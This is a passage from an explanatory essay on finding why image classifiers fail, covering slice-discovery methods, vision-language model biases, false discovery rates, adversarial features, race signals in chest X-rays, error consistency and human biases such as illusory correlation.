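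To test the descriptions, the researchers used CLIP to find photographs that might fit each one and confirmed up to 40 by eye. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they found fewer than 15 suitable photographs and could not run the test. Among the rest, 73 percent of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49 percent for PlaneSpot's groups and 35 percent for random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant.

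The students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 pictures in a group, compared with 9 for random mistakes. But descriptions that fitted more pictures were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60 percent of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent of all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. This casts doubt on the conclusions of many earlier evaluations, which counted a group as a success if people could describe it.

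Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms show an unrepresentative sample of each group. Suppose a network misses 20 of 200 giraffes that stand behind trees. An algorithm that favors high error rates may return mostly those 20 and leave out the 180 that the network found. "Giraffes behind trees" would then describe the returned pictures perfectly, even though the network finds 90% of such giraffes. The students would again have had few successes to compare with the failures.

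People also described the same pictures differently. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were equivalent for only 25 percent of the algorithms' groups. For one of these, all three said that the network missed broccoli on pizza. For 30 percent of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

### Vision-language models as viewers

Using a vision-language model instead saves time and might also reduce bias. Alblas and colleagues checked some of GPT-5 mini's words by hand and found that they fitted between 79 and 100 percent of the dog photographs in a group. The model did worse when the researchers damaged the photographs with blur, artificial rain and blacked-out areas. It correctly described one group as "cropped" and "blur", but also as "indoor", which did not consistently fit the pictures.

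In a set of military vehicle images, one group of 57 came almost entirely from a single low-quality video, and the classifier was right on only 44 percent of them. The model described the group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". This leaves out the poor image quality, and words like "angle" and "lighting" could apply to any photograph.

Konforti and colleagues found similar problems when they applied older naming tools to a group of women whom their network had classified as men. One tool returned "native" and Domino returned "man", which only repeats the network's wrong answer. But nobody knows what caused those errors, so this example can't show that CB-SLICE's explanation was right.

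A vision-language model may also describe what such pictures usually show instead of what the given picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by altering pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17 percent, and 76 percent of their answers matched the usual number. When asked directly whether a five-legged animal had four legs, they mostly said yes.

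The models seem to have had the information they needed to count the legs. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of such models' vision components, and it got the number of legs right 95 percent of the time. Removing the background raised the models' own accuracy from 17 to 38 percent, which suggests that familiar surroundings help trigger the usual answer.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by sampling several answers to each question. With eight attempts instead of one, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. This is weaker evidence because more attempts also increase the chance of a lucky guess.

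Later models do better, but unevenly. ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a page about the company's own models, lists results for a test of the same name: 77 percent for Seed2.0 Pro, 51 for Gemini 3 Pro, 28 for GPT-5.2 and 21 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that GPT-5's average accuracy fell from 78 percent on original images to 47 percent on altered ones. Accuracy fell from 93 to 15 percent on counting questions but rose from 73 to 85 percent on industrial images.

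*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with people on 554 pairs of pictures made to differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 92 percent on the normal pictures to 50 percent on the altered ones, and in 77 percent of the errors on altered pictures, the model gave the usual number. People saw each picture for a few seconds, and their majority vote was correct for 99 percent of the normal pictures and 98 percent of the altered ones.

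The models wrongly gave the usual number of parts for about two thirds of the images with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added. Warning the models that some images had been altered raised their accuracy by 4 points, as did letting four of them reason before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 were not tested and may do better.

On these tests, the models relied on prior knowledge much more than people did. The tests use strange pictures and counting questions, so they don't measure how often a model will misname a slice of ordinary photographs. But they suggest that a model describing a collage of huskies might mention snow that isn't there, because huskies often appear in snow, or might fail to notice that none of the dogs has a leash.

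These errors can also distort the tests that follow. Zhang and colleagues use yes-or-no questions, which Alzahrani and colleagues avoided because vision-language models tend to answer "yes". If this tendency is the same for every image, it won't change the ranking, but more images will pass the cutoff of 0.5. The bias is a bigger problem if the model wrongly detects the attribute more often in blurry images than in sharp ones. The classifier probably fails more on blurry images too, so the attribute would appear to be associated with errors even if it had nothing to do with them.

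### Testing a slice on new images

An algorithm that searches for groups with high error rates will find some by chance. Suppose a classifier gets 5.2 percent of huskies wrong at random, and someone divides 2,000 husky photographs into 40 groups of 50. There is about an 84 percent chance that at least one group contains six or more mistakes, an error rate of at least 12 percent. On new photographs of the same kind, that group's error rate would be about 5 percent. Algorithms that also use the errors to form the groups, as Domino does, exaggerate the error rates more.

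The team should test these groups on fresh images, as it would test ideas from visual inspection. It runs slice discovery on one half of the test set, writes down each group's name as a rule ("snow covers most of the ground"), and applies the rules to the other half. It should test the name as well as the group, because it will act on the name. If it plans to collect more photographs of huskies in snow, it needs to know whether the classifier does badly on such photographs in general, not just on the ones the algorithm picked.

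When several candidate slices are tested, some may pass by chance even on new images. The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of any false alarms, but it discards many real slices. A team that will follow up on each slice anyway may accept a few false ones, as long as the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false slices among those it keeps, is small.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each slice, the team computes a p-value, which is the probability of an error-rate difference at least as large as the one observed if the slice were no worse than the rest. The team then sorts the m slices from smallest p-value to largest and compares the k-th p-value with q × k/m, where q is the false discovery rate it will accept. The table shows the first six of ten invented slices, with q = 0.05.

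| Rank | Candidate slice | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog far away | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Snow on the ground | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Dog behind a fence | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Photograph taken at dusk | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Puppy | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| 6 | Red collar | 0.120 | 0.030 |

The team finds the last row whose p-value is within its threshold, here the fourth, and keeps that slice and all those above it. This includes the fence slice, although its p-value is above its own threshold. If none of the ten slices were real, about 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 of them would have p-values below 0.02 by chance. Four slices do, so false ones should make up no more than about 0.2/4 = 5 percent of those four. Without any correction the team would have kept five slices, and with Bonferroni only two. The 5 percent limit is guaranteed for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related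 ones, but not for every kind of overlap between slices.

In the study by Alblas and colleagues, the weakest group of dog photographs had 14 images and an accuracy of 71 percent, or four mistakes. At the overall error rate of 10 percent, a group of 14 would have four or more mistakes about 4 percent of the time. That would be significant if it were the only group tested, but because it is the worst of nine, its p-value would have to be below 0.05/9 = 0.0056. Neither this group nor any other comes close. A group with twice as many images and the same error rate, or 8 mistakes in 28, would just pass.

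### Why a confirmed slice is still an association

A slice that passes on new images has a higher error rate, but the shared attribute may not be the cause. Snow could pass even if distance causes all the errors, because snow and distance will also occur together in the new photographs. In the vehicle data, the group with 44 percent accuracy was essentially one video, so the errors could come from its low resolution, its camera angles or the vehicles in it. Testing more frames from that video would only confirm the high error rate, but editing one attribute at a time could show which of these is responsible.

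The X-ray classifier with the flipped labels shows that a correct slice can still suggest the wrong repair. The word "portable" came up consistently for the classifier's mistakes. In that dataset the word indicates frontal X-rays, so it led to the right images. Liu and colleagues had created the fault by flipping labels in the training data, so the repair was to correct those labels and retrain the network. A hospital might instead have concluded from the word that its portable machines took poor pictures, and replaced them.

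## What networks use and people cannot see

Every check so far starts from an attribute that a person or a vision-language model has put into words, such as snow, distance or a side view. But a classifier can learn any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label, including patterns people wouldn't notice. If one of those causes an error, an engineer can inspect a representative sample without preconceptions and still blame the wrong thing.

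### Predictive patterns too faint to see

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes affect patterns that really do predict the label in ordinary photographs. Many researchers had previously treated such images as glitches.

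They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y × f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over all images. The number then tends to be higher for one class than for the other. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful even when someone makes the most harmful small change δ to every image:

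E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

How furry an animal looks is probably a robust feature, since an imperceptible change can't make a furry dog look hairless. A useful feature is "non-robust" if an imperceptible change can stop it from being useful.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a class at random, changed the image imperceptibly so that a standard network would assign it to that class, and relabeled it to match. An image that still plainly showed a dog might now be labeled "truck". They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained on the original images and 10 percent for guessing. On a reduced version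 of ImageNet, the corresponding networks got 87.9 and 96.6 percent.

The changes might also have added faint traces of visible features, so a second experiment made the visible features misleading by giving every image of a class the same wrong label. If all the dogs were labeled "cat", for example, a network that learned what the dogs looked like would call every dog in the test set a cat. The new networks still got 43.7 percent right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the reduced ImageNet, although visible features could only have lowered these scores.

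So patterns that people can't see are enough for fairly accurate classification, and networks learn them even when visible patterns also predict the training labels. The experiments do not measure how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns to classify any one photograph. Some adversarial examples exploit flaws in one network's weights rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs".

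It is unclear why people miss the patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people's eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that they may be unable to take in fine detail spread over a whole image. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the patterns are closely connected to visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem, and that others are artifacts of the dataset.

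An artifact of this kind could easily mislead the engineer with the huskies. Suppose most of the snow photographs come from one website, whose image compression leaves a faint trace that the classifier associates with wolves. The classifier would then fail more often on snow photographs, including new ones, and the engineer would have no reason to sort the pictures by compression.

### Small sets of pixels that are enough

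Adversarial examples are altered images, so one might hope that networks use more sensible evidence in unaltered ones. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested this by looking for the smallest part of a photograph that a network needs to give a confident answer. They call such a part a sufficient input subset. It is a minimal set S of pixels for which

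f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where f_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and x_S is the image with every pixel outside S replaced by an average value. The threshold τ might be 0.99. To find S, an algorithm repeatedly blanks the pixel whose loss lowers the network's confidence least, so that the most important pixels remain until the end.

On CIFAR-10, the average subset at this threshold contained less than 5 percent of each image's 1,024 pixels, or about 50. To compare networks directly with people, Carter and colleagues kept the last 5 percent of pixels in every image. The table gives the accuracies for one type of network, ResNet18.

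| Test images | Network trained on full images | Network trained on the same kind of images | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 95.2% | 95.2% | about 94% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8% | 95.0% | 19.2% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% | not tested |

The figure of 19.2 percent comes from four people who each classified 100 images. They did somewhat better than chance, perhaps because a few blue pixels suggest a ship or an airplane.

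The search keeps exactly those pixels that preserve the network's answer, which makes the network's 94.8 percent less surprising. Carter and colleagues therefore trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these networks did as well as networks trained on full images. This is better evidence that the pixels carry real information about the class. However, the pixels were selected using a network that had processed the full image, so the selection itself may reveal the class. The subsets were also specific to one network. A second ResNet18, trained on full images in the same way, classified only 25.8 percent of the first one's subsets correctly.

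For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster search that blanks many pixels at a time. The Inception v3 network needed, on average, only 9 percent of an image's pixels to be at least 90 percent confident. Many of these pixels lay near the borders. In a pizza image they showed mainly the plate and the table, and in a traffic light image they showed mainly the sky.

The location of these subsets depends partly on the search algorithm. On CIFAR-10, the fast search also favored the edges, while the slower one had found different subsets. One photograph can also contain several subsets that are each enough on their own. Finding one at the border therefore does not show that the network recognizes pizzas by their tables, or that it needed those pixels when the pizza was in view.

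Carter and colleagues also found that the subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, so they should have needed more pixels to reach the same threshold. The researchers take the smaller subsets as a sign that meaningless patterns contribute to real mistakes. This is an association across many images, so it doesn't show what caused any particular mistake.

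### Race recognition in X-rays

Medical imaging has a well-studied case of a pattern that networks detect and experts do not. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

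For Black patients, the AUC on chest X-rays was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it stayed at 0.96 or above when the researchers tested a network on a different X-ray dataset. For mammograms it was 0.81. The article does not report how well radiologists do at this task, but it describes a widespread belief among them that the task is almost impossible.

Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations one at a time.

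| Candidate explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone, in two datasets | 0.61, 0.57 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from all of these, without the X-ray | 0.65 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray, in two datasets | 0.96, 0.94 |

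Body mass index predicts race barely better than chance, so it can't explain an AUC of 0.97 on its own. The networks also did well within each weight group, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99, and among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Removing the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, made little difference, although the researchers couldn't check that this removed all the bone. A network trained on data with equal rates of disease reached an AUC of only 0.75, which fits less well with the other results. Balancing the data may have left it with fewer images to learn from.

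The next tests used degraded images. A low-pass filter keeps coarse shapes and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the blurring was severe. Networks trained on high-pass images still did well even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognize the images as X-rays. At a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels, the AUC was still above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 it was better than chance.

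Gichoya and colleagues also divided each X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. When they covered the regions heatmaps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

Networks trained on filtered or cropped images show where information about race exists, but a network trained on whole X-rays may use only some of it. Visual inspection fails here because information about race is spread over the whole image and over both coarse and fine detail, so a person can't find it by looking in one place.

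### How the X-rays were taken

These tests did not show whether the networks recognize something about the patient or about how the hospital took the picture. Gichoya and colleagues thought the hospital explanation unlikely because networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognized race, and in two of the datasets all patients had gone through the same process, "presumably independently of race".

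Later work disputes this. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter (2024), who found that technical factors such as the view position contribute a great deal to race recognition. Lotter also reported that correcting for such factors reduced a bias toward missing disease in some groups of patients.

View position means the direction of the X-ray beam. Hospitals often image very sick patients in bed with the beam entering from the front, while patients who can stand usually have it enter from the back. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a dataset in which 75.9 percent of the X-rays of White patients and 68.9 percent of those of Black patients were front-entry images. Guessing a patient's group from the view alone would give an AUC of 0.5 + (0.759 − 0.689)/2,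 or about 0.54. The view alone therefore explains very little in that dataset, but a network may combine many small technical differences like this one.

Other studies also point to acquisition or confounding. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos across hospitals. Race prediction was less accurate, did not transfer well between hospitals, and seemed to rely on factors already known to differ between groups. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system of vision-language models to describe differences between sets of X-rays, and concluded that networks separate racial groups by how the images were acquired, not by anatomy. But the system's top-ranked description scored only 47 percent on a test with known answers, so this conclusion is better treated as a hypothesis.

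Networks may also use anatomical cues. In the 2023 study with generated images, a model exaggerated the features that shifted a network's race prediction, and people then described the differences they saw, such as bones that looked more conspicuous and collarbones that sat lower relative to the top of the lungs. Some patterns that people overlook may therefore become visible once a model amplifies them, though according to the study, some of the differences could reflect social and environmental factors.

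### Recognizing an attribute and using it

A network that can recognize race might not use it in diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.64, far below the figures for networks trained to recognize race from the start. The two studies used different test sets, so the comparison is only rough.

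Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested use more directly. They predicted whether a patient was Black or White from the vectors that six networks produce for each X-ray, with an average AUC of 0.83. They then subtracted the part of each vector that a linear formula could predict from race and trained a new disease classifier on what remained. Its AUC fell by 0.0015 on average. Heart failure was harder to detect in the vectors, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the disease classifier's AUC by 0.018, about twelve times as much.

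The subtraction removes only linear traces. A small neural network could still recover race from the remaining vectors with an AUC of 0.91, so a diagnostic network might use race in nonlinear ways. When Kim and colleagues removed five of the attributes with a nonlinear method, race and sex again mattered least. The disease classifiers nevertheless performed unequally across racial groups, with an average AUC gap of 0.069, and removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the gap.

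A hospital can check whether its classifier fails more often for some patients by comparing error rates by recorded race, view position, machine and hospital. Looking at the missed diagnoses would not reveal this, because radiologists would not see which patients belong to which group. Risk ratios and strata work for attributes nobody can see, as long as they are recorded. The engineer with the huskies could likewise sort the photographs by website, camera or file format.

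### How well people predict a network's mistakes

People miss many of the patterns that networks use, but they are fairly good at telling which images are difficult for networks. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2022) compared 11 very different networks on the ImageNet validation set. They called an image "trivial" if at least 10 of the networks classified it correctly and "impossible" if at least 10 classified it incorrectly. By this measure, 46.0 percent of the images were trivial and 11.5 percent were impossible.

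They then showed people pairs made up of one trivial and one impossible image and asked which would be easier for a network. People chose correctly 81.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Individual participants scored between 72 and 89 percent, and they did not need experience with machine learning.

In a second experiment, eight people described 100 images from each group and 100 from the group in between. Networks did worse on images that contained several kinds of object, lacked a clear main subject or were presented oddly. Average accuracy was 61 percent for images that people found normal and 34 percent for those they found very odd. No single factor accounted for the difference between the groups.

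This is a useful skill, but the test was easy because it left out the 42.5 percent of images on which the networks disagreed. An engineer diagnosing a particular classifier will often be interested in those images. Some of the impossible images probably also had wrong labels. Meding and colleagues checked that known label errors did not explain their results, but they relied on an estimate that about 6 percent of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong. Volkov and colleagues later relabeled images and put the figure at 12 percent.

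Guessing which wrong answer a network will give is a different task. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested about 1,800 people on it, using 48 adversarial images. According to VentureBeat, participants in the simplest version saw an image and chose between the network's label and a label from another image in the set. In a harder version, they chose among all 48 labels. In others, they saw handwritten digits with a few added marks, or everyday objects with small visible alterations, and guessed what the network had mistaken them for. People did far better than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to such errors than most researchers had assumed.

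Dujmović and colleagues (2020) replied that the result depends on the images and the answer options. If a picture shows something round and brown with a hole, anyone can choose "bagel" over "rooster", but choosing between "bagel" and "pretzel" is harder. With 48 labels, chance is about 2 percent, so a person who is right 10 percent of the time is far above chance but still usually wrong.

Whether a person can predict a network's answer also depends on the kind of image. Many of Zhou and Firestone's pictures contained visible hints, such as extra strokes beside a digit. The changes that Ilyas and colleagues made to their training images leave no such hints, so a person who sees an ordinary dog cannot tell whether the network will answer "truck" or "frog".

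Networks also tend to fail on the same images as each other more than on the same images as people. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) compared three sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 with the predictions of networks trained by 13 different methods. The networks were more accurate overall, at 84.5 to 90 percent against about 82 percent for people, but people did better on the images the networks were least confident about. As the networks' confidence rose, their accuracy rose about nine times as steeply as people's did. The networks' errors still overlapped when the researchers trained them on different people's labels or used different types of network.

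### Error consistency

When a mistake looks like one a person would make, it is tempting to assume that the network sees the image as people do. A better test is to have people and the network classify the same images and compare the two sets of mistakes. Two sets of mistakes always overlap somewhat by chance, and error consistency, which Meding and colleagues used to compare networks, corrects for this:

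κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of images that two classifiers both get right or both get wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Once agreement is corrected for chance, a score of 0 means that the mistakes overlap only as much as chance would predict, and a negative score means that they overlap less.

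Suppose a network has an accuracy of 90 percent and a person 80 percent. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they actually agree on 80 percent of the images, then

κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

On 1,000 images, this would mean that the network got 100 wrong and the person got 50 of those wrong too. About 20 shared mistakes would be expected by chance, and the person also got 150 images wrong that the network got right. Someone who looked only at the network's 100 mistakes would not see those 150, and might be struck by how human the network's mistakes seem.

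Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can go. Even if the person had missed every image that the network missed, agreement would have been 90 percent and κ only 0.62. A low κ may partly reflect a difference in accuracy, so κ is easiest to compare between pairs with similar accuracies.

Meding and colleagues found κ values of about 0.7 between variants of one network on ImageNet, whichever part of the design they changed. After they removed the trivial images, which nearly every network gets right, and the impossible ones, which nearly every network gets wrong, κ fell close to zero for many pairs of networks. Most of the agreement had come from the removed images, so a high κ on a whole test set does not show that two networks work alike.

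The estimate also needs a confidence interval, because it depends heavily on a small number of shared mistakes. With 100 images, the example would include only about five. The standard large-sample formula then gives a 95 percent interval from roughly 0 to 0.46, which is compatible with no relationship. With 1,000 images, the interval narrows to between 0.16 and 0.30. A team that wants to claim that one network's errors are more humanlike than another's needs enough images to estimate the difference between the two values, and should test both networks on the same images.

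Wrong labels can make κ misleadingly high. Suppose 5 percent of the labels in a test set are wrong, and a person and a network both name every object correctly. Both will appear to fail on exactly the mislabeled images, so κ will be 1. κ also doesn't depend on which wrong answer each gives. If a person calls a husky a malamute and the network calls it a wolf, that counts as agreement.

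## How a viewer's expectations enter, and how to blind the viewer

People miss many of the patterns that networks use, but they also see patterns that aren't there. Most people already associate wolves with snow when they open a folder of huskies that a classifier has labeled "wolf". Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how such associations affect the way people read data, often by asking them to look through a set of cases and report which features occur together, much as an engineer does.

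### Illusory correlations

An illusory correlation is a link that people report between two things that are unrelated, less closely related than reported, or related in the opposite direction. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman produced the classic example in 1967 using the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws people and a clinician infers personality traits and symptoms from the drawings. The Chapmans first asked clinicians which features of a drawing indicate which traits. Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) report in *Illusory Correlation* that 91 percent of the clinicians took unusual eyes as a sign of suspiciousness and 82 percent took a large head as a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had found no such links.

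The Chapmans then showed 108 students 45 drawings, each with statements about the symptoms of the person who had supposedly drawn it. They had paired the drawings and symptoms so that no feature of the drawings was correlated with any symptom. The students still reported the links that the clinicians believed in. Bowling Green State University's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003) summarizes five follow-up experiments.

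| Students | What the Chapmans changed | Illusory links |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | Students looked at the drawings on three successive days | No weaker |
| 44 | Students heard about the test but saw no drawings | Same links |
| 38 | Expected links ran in the opposite direction in the data | Weaker, but still present |
| 41 | Students had more time and could win $20 for accuracy | Still present |
| 42 | Students could also sort the cards and take notes | Still present |

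The 44 students who saw no drawings guessed the same links that the other students reported seeing in the drawings. So those other students may mostly have been reporting what they would have said anyway.

In 1969 the Chapmans found that an expected link can also hide a real one. They studied the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. They asked 32 clinicians which answers indicated homosexuality in men, which psychiatrists classed as a mental disorder at the time. The clinicians named answers that sounded related but had no diagnostic value, and overlooked the less obvious answers that research supported. The Chapmans then gave students made-up cases in which the less obvious answers did go with the diagnosis, but the students still reported the ones that sounded related. They noticed the real link only after the Chapmans removed the misleading answers from the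 cases. Similarly, an engineer who expects a link with snow might not notice that most of the misclassified huskies are far away.

Unexpected links are hard to see in any case. BGSU describes a 1979 survey in which psychologists who specialize in measurement estimated correlations from scatterplots. They tended to see no relationship when the correlation was below 0.2. In the engineer's second test set, the network fails on snow photographs four times as often as on the rest, yet the correlation between snow and error is only 0.18. Looking through a folder of photographs differs from reading a scatterplot, but a fourfold difference in error rates can evidently be quite a weak visual pattern.

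King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, studied where the illusory links come from. They gave 78 students a book of 40 handwriting samples, randomly paired with invented personality profiles, and warned them that handwriting might not predict personality at all. After 15 minutes with the book, the students judged how strongly each handwriting feature went with each trait. A separate group of 80 students, who heard nothing about handwriting, rated how close in meaning the words for the features and traits were, such as "fast" and "impulsive". These ratings explained 47 percent of the variation in the first group's average judgments. Half of the first group had a book in which every personality score was reversed, but this made little difference, and the two halves' average judgments correlated at 0.83.

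Training does not necessarily help. In a 1976 experiment with a personality questionnaire, undergraduates reported illusory links for 6 of 10 statements about behavior, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for 9. The evidence on whether people learn from seeing more cases is mixed. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, a paper on a similar illusion, cites one study in which illusory beliefs about social groups faded with longer training and another in which they lasted. The first study asked for judgments every few cases, and the second asked only at the end.

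None of these participants was diagnosing a classifier. Relying on expectations is also sometimes reasonable. Backgrounds mislead some classifiers, so an engineer has good reason to suspect snow before looking. But if the engineer would have blamed the snow without opening the folder, seeing snow there supports that explanation less than it seems to.

### Looking for cases that fit

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. Watts and colleagues use a four-cell table to connect it to illusory correlation. For the huskies, the cells count the images that were misclassified with snow, correct with snow, misclassified without snow, and correct without snow. Judging whether snow and errors go together requires all four counts, but people pay most attention to the first.

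Doherty, Falgout and colleagues measured this in four experiments with 131 people, which BGSU summarizes. Participants went through individual records, such as days with or without cloud seeding and with or without rain, and chose which were worth keeping to judge whether the two were linked. Only 12 percent kept all four kinds of record, and only 21 percent kept the records in which neither had happened. The corresponding pictures in the engineer's test set are the correctly classified huskies without snow, and few people would think to open those to explain an error.

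In a 1960 experiment on how people test their own ideas, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each set followed the rule, and announced the rule when they felt sure. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24, which followed the rule. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right on their first announcement. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule but follows the actual one.

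An engineer can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the classifier fails on huskies in front of anything bright and white, including walls and sand. If the engineer suspects snow and checks more snow photographs, the error rate will be high every time. Only bright photographs without snow can show that the snow explanation is too narrow.

The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's guess is often a sensible strategy. It failed in Wason's task because the students' guesses were narrower than the rule. But if the engineer had suspected all outdoor photographs when only snow caused errors, looking at more of them would quickly have turned up many that the classifier got right. Nobody knows beforehand whether a guess is too narrow or too broad, so it is safer to test both cases that fit it and cases that don't.

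Having a specific question can also stop people from noticing other things. In *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave 33 students invented data on people's body mass index and daily steps. Some students had specific hypotheses to test, such as whether men and women differed in their steps. The others only had to say what they could conclude. A plot of the data showed a gorilla. Nine of the 14 students without a hypothesis found it, compared with 5 of the 19 who had one.

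Yanai and Lercher describe the students without a hypothesis as almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but that is an odds ratio. Of these students, 64 percent found it, compared with 26 percent of those with a hypothesis, a ratio of about 2.4. With so few students, the true ratio could be much smaller. In a published reply, Teppo Felin and colleagues argued that nobody looks at data without some expectation. The students with a hypothesis may also have had less reason to plot the data, since they could answer their questions by calculation. Still, the experiment suggests that an engineer should look through some images with an open question before checking for snow.

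### Sixteen million judgments of photographs

These experiments used small groups and mostly artificial material. A much larger dataset on photographs comes from a *New York Times* quiz in March 2021. Readers saw a street scene and guessed whether most of the neighborhood had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 16,135,392 guesses about 10,000 images, or roughly 1,600 per image.

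A wrong guess does not always mean that the reader made an avoidable mistake, because a street scene may give no useful clue or a misleading one. To estimate how well anyone could do, the researchers trained a network on 52,025 other street scenes and combined its predictions with the share of readers who had guessed "Trump". This combined model was right for 75.2 percent of the test images. The readers' majority vote was right for 70.7 percent, and individual guesses were right 62.7 percent of the time. The gaps divide the readers' errors into three parts:

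noise = 100 − 75.2 = 24.8 points

bias = 75.2 − 70.7 = 4.5 points

variance = 70.7 − 62.7 = 8.0 points

Noise is the error that even the best model could not avoid. Bias is the extra error in the majority vote, and variance is the error from readers disagreeing. If a better model could find more clues in the images, some of what counts as noise here is really bias, so 4.5 points is a lower limit.

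Adding viewers and taking a majority vote reduces random variation in their judgments, but it keeps any expectation that most of them share. For example, the clinicians in the Chapmans' study strongly agreed with each other but were wrong.

To find out what misled the readers, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues looked at the 21 test images where more than 60 percent of readers guessed "Trump" but the model gave Trump less than a 20 percent chance. Only 19 percent of these neighborhoods had voted for Trump. Pickup trucks appeared in 15 of the 21 images (71 percent), compared with 41 percent of a random sample of 100. All 21 also showed wide stretches of open sky.

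The researchers noticed both attributes by looking at a small set of selected images, so the objections already raised against inspecting mistakes apply here too. The difference for trucks has a p-value of about 0.01, which would be good evidence if trucks were the only thing they might have noticed. The evidence for open sky, which suggests a thinly populated area, is stronger because they followed it up using recorded population density. Among images the model gave the same chance, readers guessed "Trump" more often in less dense neighborhoods.

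### The dispute over looking at examples

Leavitt and Morcos warn that visual inspection gives researchers too much freedom. Someone studying a set of pictures can choose which ones to show, what to count and when to stop, and each choice can favor the result they hope for. They can also adjust the settings of a feature visualization until it looks meaningful. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition as a source of falsifiable hypotheses, and to be most suspicious of the pictures that feel most convincing.

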